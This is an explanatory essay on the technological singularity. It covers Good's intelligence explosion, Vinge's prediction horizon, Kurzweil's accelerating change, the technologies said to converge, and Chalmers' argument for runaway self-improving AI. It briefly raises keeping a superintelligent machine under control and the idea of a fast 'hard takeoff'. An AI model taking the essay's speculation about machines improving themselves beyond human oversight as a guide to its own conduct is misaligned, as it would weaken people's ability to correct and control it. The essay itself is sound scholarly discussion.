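# The technological singularity: what it claims, which technologies are said to converge, and the dates proposed for it

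## What is the technological singularity supposed to be?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that it transforms human civilisation. In most accounts, the main cause is the arrival of minds more capable than human ones. These minds might be machines or people enhanced by technology. They would take over invention, and change would then be faster than in any earlier revolution.

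The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. Some writers who applied the word to human history were thinking of speed, others of intelligence, and others of the limits of forecasting. Much of the confusion over whether and when the singularity will come stems from these differences.

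### From an obituary to a bestseller

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers, died in February 1957. A year later, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. His single sentence on the subject gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention thinking machines. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, since he used quotation marks for von Neumann's words in the previous sentence, about how humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, but not in this one. It is therefore unclear which of them chose the word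 "singularity", though later writers have usually credited von Neumann.

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper is mainly about a theory of how the brain handles meaning, and only about four of its nearly sixty pages deal with ultraintelligent machines and their value. In a passage that Vinge later quoted at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far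 behind.

The word "all" matters because it includes designing machines. A program that beats everyone at chess would not start a chain of better machines, because skill at chess doesn't help build the next program. A machine that was excellent only at designing machines might start one, even if it wrote badly. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it before the end of the twentieth century. In his summary of the paper, he wrote that human survival depended on building it early. He declined to describe its successors, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", since machines would design them.

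Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, made that last thought the centre of the idea. He recalled in 2001 that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in January 1983, in a short column for the magazine Omni, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the key passage. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history reaches a transition as "impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He drew partly on his experience as a novelist, arguing that a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

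The column is about what people can know. Ten years later, in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge defined the singularity by its cause, the "imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence", whether through computers, networks, brain–computer links or biology. He kept the earlier effect too, calling the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Von Neumann seemed to him to have been thinking of ordinary progress that had become very fast, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. By this standard, a world with free energy and a cure for ageing but no mind greater than a human one has not been through a singularity.

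Vinge distinguished two kinds of greater-than-human intelligence. He called a mind like ours that runs much faster "weak superhumanity", and a mind of a better kind "strong superhumanity". He doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

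Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a mass readership. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and affects people's lives so deeply, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". Vinge's singularity is an event with an identifiable cause, whereas Kurzweil's is a period within a long trend. He argues that technology has been growing exponentially all along, and that some time before the middle of this century the growth will be so steep that it looks vertical, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves. Enhanced people will keep up, because in his account humans merge with their machines, and only those who choose to be left behind will be. He also uses Good's passage as an epigraph, but ends the quotation just before the condition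 about control.

### Three schools, and why their strong forms conflict

By the mid-2000s people were using the word "singularity" for all of this. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI researcher who advocated Good's version, sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technological change accelerates because advances in technology speed up further advances. People therefore underestimate future change when they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lives. The school's strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

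Vinge's school holds that the future has a prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon. It argues that human brains have produced all progress so far, so once technology improves on the brain, the future will be different in kind and stranger than most science fiction. The strong form of the claim holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superior mind will do requires being as clever as it is. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play chess at its level.

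The core claim of the third school, the intelligence explosion, is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process would quickly reach superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the best human ones, before physical limits stopped it.

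The core claims support one another, but the strong claims do not, as Yudkowsky shows with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose a forecaster extends that trend to 2099 and also expects smarter-than-human AI well before then. The forecast assumes that progress will remain predictable and continue at the same rate after the AI arrives. On the strong prediction-horizon view, the forecaster cannot say anything about 2099, because that would require outguessing a greater mind. On the strong intelligence-explosion view, the forecast is too low, because human engineers set the old doubling time and their AI successors would think at the speed of transistors.

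Kurzweil writes that by the end of this century the machine part of human intelligence will exceed the unaided brain by a factor of "trillions of trillions". He says information technology doubles roughly every year, and at that rate it would multiply about a trillion trillion times in eighty years. His forecast therefore looks very much like the present trend continued past the singularity. He could reply that the trend has always included feedback from better tools, and that superhuman designers are just the next tool. That may be right, but it is an extra assumption that the past trend cannot test, because no past designer was superhuman.

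The other two strong claims also conflict, though Yudkowsky doesn't explain how. The claim that a superintelligence will keep improving itself until it reaches physical limits is a prediction about what a superintelligence will do, and the other claim holds that such predictions are impossible.

Vinge held all three ideas in a weaker form. He based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, expected greater minds to create still greater ones on a shorter time scale, and thought our models would fail after that. These ideas don't contradict each other, because he extends the hardware trend only as far as the event.

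### Nine meanings

Three schools turned out to be a short count. In 2010 Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature:

- Accelerating change, from Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- Self-improving technology, from Flake: better technology allows people to develop still better technology sooner.
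- Intelligence explosion, from Good and Yudkowsky: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
- Emergence of superintelligence, from the Singularity Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky helped to found: technology creates smarter-than-human minds, by whatever path.
- Prediction horizon, from Vinge: rapid change or superhuman intelligence puts the future out of reach of present knowledge.
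- Phase transition, from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen: life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, as it would if artificial minds succeeded humanity.
- Complexity disaster, from Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West: growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and less stability, until a crisis after which the system must behave differently.
- Inflexion point, from the physicist Theodore Modis and from an old list of questions and answers by the Extropians, a transhumanist group: technology follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops accelerating and begins to slow.
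- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date. Few people, if any, find this plausible.

The inflexion point is the only definition in the list under which the singularity starts a slowdown rather than a period of faster or stranger change. Yudkowsky objected impatiently that a moment of fastest development is just a definition, and he could not see what made it an interesting point in history or what followed from it. Sandberg does argue for it. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, each discovery eventually makes the next one harder, and knowledge must level off. The singularity would then be the historically brief period between having almost no technology and having nearly all the technology there can be.

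Ordinary usage has drifted just as far. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites a 1989 story that credits the idea to Vinge but describes only change too fast for people to keep up with, a notion he later distinguished from his own. In 2011 a writer in the New Yorker described the singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as human intelligence, if not stronger, whereas Vinge would place equality one step before the singularity.

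The meanings also do not imply each other. Sandberg describes a case in which superintelligence arrives without acceleration. Human intelligence stays level while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year and eventually passes it. Because people are bad at telling apart systems far below human level, the machines seem to make no progress for a long time and then suddenly overtake us, though their rate of progress never changed.

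People who agree on what the singularity means can still disagree about where it would happen and how long it would take. It might begin in one machine or small group, or involve the whole economy, and it might take hours or generations. In a talk, Vinge (2005) called a transition that lasts years a "soft takeoff" and one that takes perhaps less than a hundred hours a "hard takeoff". He listed Kurzweil's book as an example of a soft takeoff, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one.

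### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Much of the argument is about the shape of a curve, and the possible shapes are easiest to tell apart by how long the quantity takes to double.

In exponential growth, the doubling time is constant. Kurzweil tells the story of a man who watches lily pads on his lake for months, sees them cover less than one per cent of it, and goes away for a few weeks. While he is gone, seven more doublings multiply the pads 128 times, and he returns to a covered lake. An exponential curve has no point at which growth becomes explosive, although Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve" where this happens. Where the curve appears to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Exponential growth alone therefore doesn't single out a date. A forecaster also needs a separate threshold, such as an estimate of the brain's computing power.

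In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the formula gives an infinite value at year 20. This point is called a finite-time singularity, and the curve itself determines its date.

Logistic growth produces an S-curve. It is at first almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, but then the doubling time lengthens and the quantity levels off below a ceiling.

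The table gives the year in which each of three quantities reaches a given size. All three start at 1 and take ten years to double for the first time.

| Size | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic, with a ceiling of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 | 34 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 | 58 |
| 32 | 50 | 19.4 | never |

When the quantity has quadrupled, the exponential and logistic columns still differ by only a year. At that stage, nobody could tell from real, noisy measurements which curve they were on. The logistic quantity grows fastest at half its ceiling, which it reaches here in about year 39. If "singularity" means the inflexion point, that year would be the singularity.

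Only the hyperbolic column leads to infinity, which is a sign that the formula has broken down. No population, economy or computer can be infinitely large, so the real quantity must leave the curve before year 20. Sandberg quotes a study of such curves, according to which singularities of this kind do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The curve cannot show what the new regime will be, because the fitted date would be the same whether growth levelled off, collapsed or continued under some other rule.

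Most people who use the word "singularity" don't mean that anything becomes infinite. Kurzweil says that growth rates will remain finite, although extraordinarily large. Vinge explained that he chose the term for a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and beyond which things are harder to know. He had put this more strongly in a 1995 interview with Wired, calling things beyond that point "completely unknowable". The common objection that nothing in nature grows to infinity therefore applies to almost none of the people it is aimed at. The better objections are about whether the growth will last long enough and whether intelligence feeds back on itself as Good supposed.

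### What a date is a date of

The word "singularity" is used for three separate events. The first is human-level AI, a machine that can do the intellectual work humans can do. The second is superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual task. Either might lead to the third, a transformed civilisation, in which factories, laboratories, governments and human bodies have changed. The three might arrive within a week of each other or over a century, and the first could happen without the others.

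Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) distinguish two claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They treat the effect on everything people value as a separate question. They also avoid the word "singularity" because the public associates it with several claims they do not defend.

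The well-known dates refer to different events. Good forecast superintelligence for the twentieth century. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was also for superintelligence, but he set a lower bar, counting any degree of greater-than-human intelligence. He thought it would soon follow human equivalence. The Australian writer Damien Broderick was dating an upheaval in human history when he wrote in 1997 of "around 2050, or maybe even 2030", a line quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person, by the end of the 2020s, and he put the singularity itself at around 2045, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported when the book came out.

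Vinge and Kurzweil nearly agree on when advanced machine intelligence will arrive. Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence by about 2029, and Vinge would have been surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is fifteen years later than Vinge's latest date because it allows time for civilisation to change irreversibly after a machine can pass for a person.

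## Which technologies are supposed to converge, and how would each speed up the others?

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expects several technologies to transform civilisation together. Intelligent machines would design better tools for medicine and manufacturing, and those tools would lead to still better machines. This process, in which separate fields merge and speed one another up, is usually called convergence. Writers disagree about which fields to list, largely because they want the list for different purposes.

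### Three lists

In 1993, Vinge listed four routes to a greater-than-human mind. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent. A large network of computers, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware.

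He grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, and thought this approach was very likely easier than building an artificial mind. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human brain, so engineers could add to it without first working out how to make one. He thought the process had already begun, because a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

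Most of Vinge's proposals for amplifying human intelligence were modest. He wanted tournaments to admit chess teams made up of a human and a computer, and he wanted decision software that both gave and took guidance. He thought the Internet was developing faster than anything else on his list and might bring about the singularity first. Direct links to the brain looked harder. A link of only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might give a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer path, but he was disappointed. One of his readers warned that it would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder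 than one with an animal's history of deadly competition.

In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) revised the list for a conference talk. He left out biology, which he said "doesn't have legs" in this context, and added Digital Gaia, a network of sensors and processors embedded in almost every object. He also noted that work on the routes was happening at the same time and that the routes affected each other.

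The US National Science Foundation had a different purpose, which was to improve human abilities. In 2002 two of its officials, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report that grew out of a workshop the previous December. It joined nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, a combination often shortened to "nano-bio-info-cogno". The report argued that cells, circuits and nerve connections all have working parts measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre, so instruments that control matter at that scale are useful in all four fields. The contributors hoped for better health, sharper senses, faster learning and fast connections between brains and machines. The central argument doesn't require a machine more intelligent than people.

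In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) names three overlapping revolutions: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Genetics means reprogramming the body, for example by switching off genes that cause disease. Nanotechnology means rebuilding bodies, brains and everything around them molecule by molecule. By "robotics" he mainly means strong AI, rather than machines that move about. He defines strong AI as computer thinking that exceeds human thinking, and he considers it the most profound of the three.

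| List | Fields | Intended result | Are greater-than-human minds essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | AI, networks, human–computer interfaces, biology | A greater-than-human mind, by any one route | Yes |
| Roco and Bainbridge, 2002 | Nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology, cognitive science | Healthier and more capable people | No |
| Kurzweil, 2006 | Genetics, nanotechnology, robotics (strong AI) | People merged with machines, and a transformed civilisation | Yes |

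### From computing to biology, and a little in return

Computing helps biologists read DNA. A sequencing machine reads DNA in fragments, and programs find the overlaps and put the fragments in order, so cheaper computing makes it practical to read more DNA. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, Kurzweil says that reading one base pair, a single "letter" of DNA, cost ten dollars in 1990 and had since fallen to a penny. The price had therefore fallen a thousandfold, or halved about ten times, though partly because of better chemistry and better machines.

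Software could speed up protein design in a similar way. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. If a program can predict the shape from the chain, a biologist can test thousands of designs on a computer and make only the promising ones.

In both cases, biologists can get biological information and choose experiments more easily. This speeds up the whole field only while those are the slow steps. A drug that takes a week to design instead of a year still needs years of trials in patients. The neuroscientist David Linden made a related objection to Kurzweil, arguing that biological data may accumulate exponentially while understanding grows much more slowly.

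In Kurzweil's account, biology does little to speed up the other technologies. He puts the capacity of a human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second and writes that changes to our genes would not appreciably alter it. He also considers proteins too weak and slow as a building material. Genetic engineering would keep people healthy for longer but would hardly add to the growth of intelligence, so one of his three revolutions is mostly outside the feedback loop that is supposed to produce the singularity. Of the other two, it may help nanotechnology most, since proteins are molecular machines and engineers can learn to build with them.

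### From nanotechnology to computing

Silicon transistors cannot shrink forever, and Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to keep making computers faster once they stopped shrinking. He describes circuits made from nanotubes, cylinders of carbon about ten atoms across and five hundred times smaller than the silicon transistors of 2005. Engineers would stack these circuits in three dimensions, so signals would have less distance to travel. The circuits could perform trillions of operations per second, compared with a few billion for the chips of the time.

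For this to work, manufacturers must place billions of tubes accurately and remove heat from the middle of a solid block of circuits. They must also do it for less than another round of improvements to silicon would cost, or nobody will pay for the change, however good the laboratory results are.

Kurzweil's use of the word "nanotechnology" can cause confusion because he applies it to any technology whose key features measure less than 100 nanometres. He notes that electronics already met this definition by 2006, so nanotechnology in this sense was already continuing the growth of computing through ordinary chipmaking. But his larger promises, such as manufacturing almost any product on demand, need machines that build things out of molecules.

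### Drexler's assembler and Smalley's objections

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described the molecular assembler in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. This proposed device would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at exactly the right place. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let random motion bring them together. An assembler would push them together, and the push could supply energy that the reaction needs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains this process, called mechanosynthesis. It also quotes Drexler's qualification, which both his critics and admirers tended to forget, that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

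*Engines of creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), the later edition of the book, argues that assemblers are possible because living cells already contain molecular machines, chemists can make complex molecules, and known physics allows the rest. Some assemblers would build copies of themselves from common raw materials, so the first few could quickly become very many.

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University and a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that this was physically impossible. To control a reaction, he reasoned, a machine would have to hold every atom taking part. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and atoms would stick to them and not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as concluding that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

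*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters in which the two men debated the idea. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers and that his machines would position whole molecules. When molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need nothing else to hold them. Enzymes, which assist reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, do precise chemistry without fingers.

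Smalley accepted the comparison, but replied that enzymes work in water, so they can't make steel, silicon crystals or anything that is unstable in water. An assembler that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would control conveyors and positioning devices, which would press molecular parts together without a solvent. Since the parts would meet only at the chosen place, most unwanted reactions would not happen. He calculated that, for suitable molecules, the machine could perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer's switches. He also explained that a moving part a million times smaller can operate a million times as often, so a factory made of such parts would produce a million times as much for its weight.

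Smalley, unpersuaded, wrote that molecules pushed together will usually react in the wrong way, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. To guide the molecules, he argued, the machine would need something very like an enzyme at the end of its arm, which would again require a liquid. He had seen no convincing argument in any of Drexler's writings that an arm could reliably perform more than "a very, very short list" of reactions.

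The dispute is about how long that list is. Drexler was right that his design had no atomic fingers. Smalley's rule about water was too strict even for enzymes, because Alexander Klibanov and other chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. But Drexler relied on calculations to argue that his reactions would be reliable, and Smalley had no calculation showing that they must fail. Experiments could settle the matter one reaction at a time, but it would take a long time to find out this way whether a whole factory is possible.

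The New Atlantis (2004) sided with Drexler because nobody had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology, but the lack of a refutation is weak evidence for a machine that nobody has built. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, also sided with Drexler and predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty and disease by the 2020s. In his own letter, Drexler described a staged programme in which engineers would first build molecular machines that work in liquid, use these to gain limited control over where reactions happen, and then build machines with greater control. He counted protein engineering as progress, so biology would contribute to the early stages.

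Smalley feared that frightening talk, such as the computer scientist Bill Joy's famous warning, would turn people against nanotechnology, while Drexler worried that false reassurance would leave the United States unprepared for a powerful technology.

### From nanotechnology to brain scans

Scanners outside the skull blur together the activity of many neurons. Kurzweil claims that scanning resolution doubles every year, and he expected a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades. Part of the improvement would come from nanobots, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across and designed at the molecular level. They would travel through the capillaries and record from nearby neurons. Kurzweil also wants them to connect the brain to computers, which would be a version of Vinge's interface route without the web of electrodes.

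Nanobots would give neuroscientists recordings from inside a living brain. Each one would need a source of power and a way to send out its data, and billions of them would have to work without blocking blood vessels or damaging tissue. Linden thought the spaces in the brain were too small for them to move around in. If Smalley was right about assemblers, there may also be no way to manufacture them.

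Assemblers matter most for nanobots and for Kurzweil's promise to remake the physical world. Some of the other links do not depend on them. Chip makers can make very small circuits by other means, and anatomists can study a dead brain without putting robots into a living one.

### From brain scans to a mind in a computer

Brain scans might help to produce a machine mind in two ways. In the one Kurzweil prefers, scientists use scans to discover how the brain recognises patterns or learns, and programmers then apply the same principles in AI. They do not need to copy the brain in detail, just as an aircraft designer can learn about lift from a bird without copying its feathers. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that researchers already had impressive models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

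This link requires the brain's methods to be simple enough to extract and useful enough on a computer to be worth the effort. AI research that takes little from the brain could also make the scan unnecessary, if programmers find a good learning method by trial and error first.

Whole brain emulation is the second way. Technicians might preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph each slice and have software trace the neurons and their connections. A computer would then run a model of that network. This would require knowing how the network's parts behave, but not why the network produces thoughts. In *Whole brain emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) considered this achievable by extending existing technologies, but did not think the same of artificial intelligence. Their report followed a 2007 Oxford workshop for specialists in brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and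 two branches of neuroscience, according to the Alignment Forum's summary.

Sandberg and Bostrom openly state the method's large assumptions. They assume that a simulation at a single level of detail can capture whatever matters below that level, and that the higher levels of organisation then emerge on their own. They also assume that scientists can understand the components at that level well enough to simulate them, that some existing or foreseeable computer can run the simulation, and that most of the body can be left out. The first assumption affects the others. If mental life depends on the individual molecules inside each nerve connection, the scan must show those molecules, scientists must understand them, and the computer must be vastly larger.

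Progress on brain emulation therefore depends on several fields, and it isn't obvious which will delay it. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated the project many times with different values for computing needs, funding, scanning and neuroscience. If emulation is feasible at all, it has a significant chance of arriving before 2064 in the model. The technology that causes the most delay varies between simulations. When emulation arrives early, a fairly coarse copy of the brain is usually good enough, while a lack of computing power is more likely to cause late arrivals.

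The first successful emulation would be no smarter than the person whose brain it copied. Running it on a faster computer would make it an example of Vinge's weak superhumanity. Its owners could also make many copies of a good scientist. Emulation is thus a fifth route to a greater-than-human mind, or perhaps a variety of Vinge's first, and it could work without anyone inventing a new kind of intelligence.

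### From AI to everything else, and once round the loop

Kurzweil called whether strong AI or full nanotechnology would come first a chicken-and-egg question. Strong AI could solve the remaining design problems in nanotechnology. Nanotechnology could provide the hardware for strong AI, and nanobots could provide the brain scans used to develop its software. He expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology to come first, but only by a few years.

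AI would supply the other fields with designs, such as a new protein, a better circuit or a smaller probe. This would speed up a field only if a lack of good designs is holding it back. A laboratory that already has more good ideas than it can test will gain very little from a machine that produces more.

Brain scanning and AI might speed each other up in a loop. Scientists scan part of the visual system finely enough to see how its neurons connect. They build a software model of it, show the model the same images as a living animal, and correct it until its responses match the animal's recorded ones. Programmers then use a method from the model, perhaps a way of recognising the same object from different angles, to improve an AI program. The program traces nerve fibres through millions of pictures of brain tissue, a job that takes people a very long time. Engineers also use it to work out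 how to arrange the sensors in a better scanner. Once they build that scanner, the scientists use it to scan another region in more detail.

An example with invented numbers shows the limit on how much time this would save. If scanning takes two years, analysis and modelling take six, and building the next scanner takes two, one turn of the loop takes ten years. If the improved AI does the analysis and modelling a hundred times faster, those six years shrink to about three weeks, but the turn still takes just over four years. A further hundredfold improvement would save only about three weeks more, because scanning and building take up nearly all the remaining time, and better analysis can do almost nothing to shorten them.

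A very capable program cannot speed up the whole loop alone, but it might if instruments and factories also became faster. This is a good argument for convergence, and also an argument against expecting too much from progress in one field.

### Mutual help and a singularity are different claims

Roco and Bainbridge claimed that the fields would help one another, and Kurzweil claims the same. This is plausible, since biologists use computers, chip makers use chemistry, and neuroscientists use both. But the 2002 report could be right about all of it, and people could live longer and learn faster, without a singularity occurring.

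Kurzweil's larger claim requires technologies to improve the ones that helped them. Computing has made it cheaper to read DNA, but reading DNA has done very little to make computers faster, so that help runs almost entirely one way. Where two technologies do improve each other, the gains can shrink or grow with each turn, and both cases count as convergence. If a 10 per cent improvement in scanning leads, through AI, to a further 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, scanning ends up a little over 20 per cent better, and people must find the next improvement themselves. If the 10 per cent leads instead to 12 per cent and then 14.4 per cent, the gains keep growing.

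Kurzweil also argues that technological change would eventually become too fast for people to follow, and that it can continue only because machine intelligence takes over. By his reasoning, without strong AI, genetics and nanotechnology would continue to help each other only as fast as human scientists could think. The 2002 report does not include this argument, so evidence that its four fields are merging is not evidence that a singularity is coming.

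### Is convergence needed at all?

I. J. Good, Yudkowsky and Vinge each describe a singularity that does not require technologies to converge. Good's intelligence explosion starts from a single machine, and Yudkowsky's self-improving mind need not wait for advances in biology or nanotechnology. Vinge described several routes, any one of which would be enough, and he counted the variety of projects that might lead to the singularity among the strongest arguments that it would happen.

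Having several routes raises the chance that at least one will work, but by less if they can fail for the same reason. If each of Vinge's four original routes had a 30 per cent chance of success, and the routes were independent, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one would work. But Vinge said that three of them rely largely on better hardware, so all three could fail if hardware stopped improving too early. Convergence makes this problem worse, because a delay in one field also delays the fields that depend on it.

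A self-improving machine could manage alone if it needed only better programs, because it could rewrite itself on the computers it already has. If it needed better chips, it would depend on chip-making, which draws on chemistry, optics and very precise machinery. Good's machine might design the chips and the equipment to make them, but it would still have to wait for a factory to produce them.

Even then, a superintelligence would need much less than Kurzweil's full programme. It would not require cures for ageing or robots in the blood, and it could arrive even if Smalley was right that molecular assemblers cannot be built. Kurzweil's transformed civilisation, with rebuilt bodies and almost any product on demand, would require something like those assemblers, whether people or machines designed them.

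## Why would the change run away instead of levelling off?

Anyone who expects runaway change has to explain why a machine that can improve itself once would keep making gains. The next improvement might be smaller or take longer to find, and the process could stall after a few rounds.

### Good's argument and the premise it needs

Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Since people designed that machine, it could design one better than itself, and so could each of its successors.

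I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his reasoning shows only that each machine is better than the last, not by how much. If the gains shrink quickly enough, every machine can be better than its designer without any of them exceeding a modest level.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument so that a critic could see which step to attack. Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

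1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to continue.

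Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing to brain emulation and to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Biological reproduction already makes human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to adjust it to make geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. But programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so Chalmers expects AI built with either to lead to AI+.

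The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. If every machine can design a successor that is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, a hundred generations multiply intelligence nearly 14,000 times. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so that the next comparable gain is no harder to achieve. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

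Someone who doubts that intelligence is a single, measurable thing can restate the argument for runaway change in terms of any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. But the other abilities people care about would then have to rise with it, and machines could become very good at writing programs while remaining mediocre at medicine.

Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which the designers get faster but not more intelligent. He traces this idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose designers always need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. If the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The whole infinite series fits into four years.

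His evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He argues that Alan Turing was only fairly slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing's efforts led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad (2024), also a philosopher, replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right to the extent that the example supports a burst of progress but provides little evidence about the hundredth generation.

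Chalmers later answered 26 commentaries in a second paper with the same main title, *The Singularity*, and was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He also repeated a teacher's parody of Good's argument. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" who teaches better than anyone alive could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains have limits. The form of Good's argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion without some reason to think that designing machines is different from training teachers.

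### The growth equation

A short equation covers most of the possibilities:

dX/dt = gX<sup>φ</sup>

Here X is the level of technology or knowledge, dX/dt is how fast it rises, and g is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing technology helps to produce more. When φ is 1, doubling X doubles the amount added each year, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. As X rises, the percentage rate falls if φ is below 1 and increases if φ is above 1.

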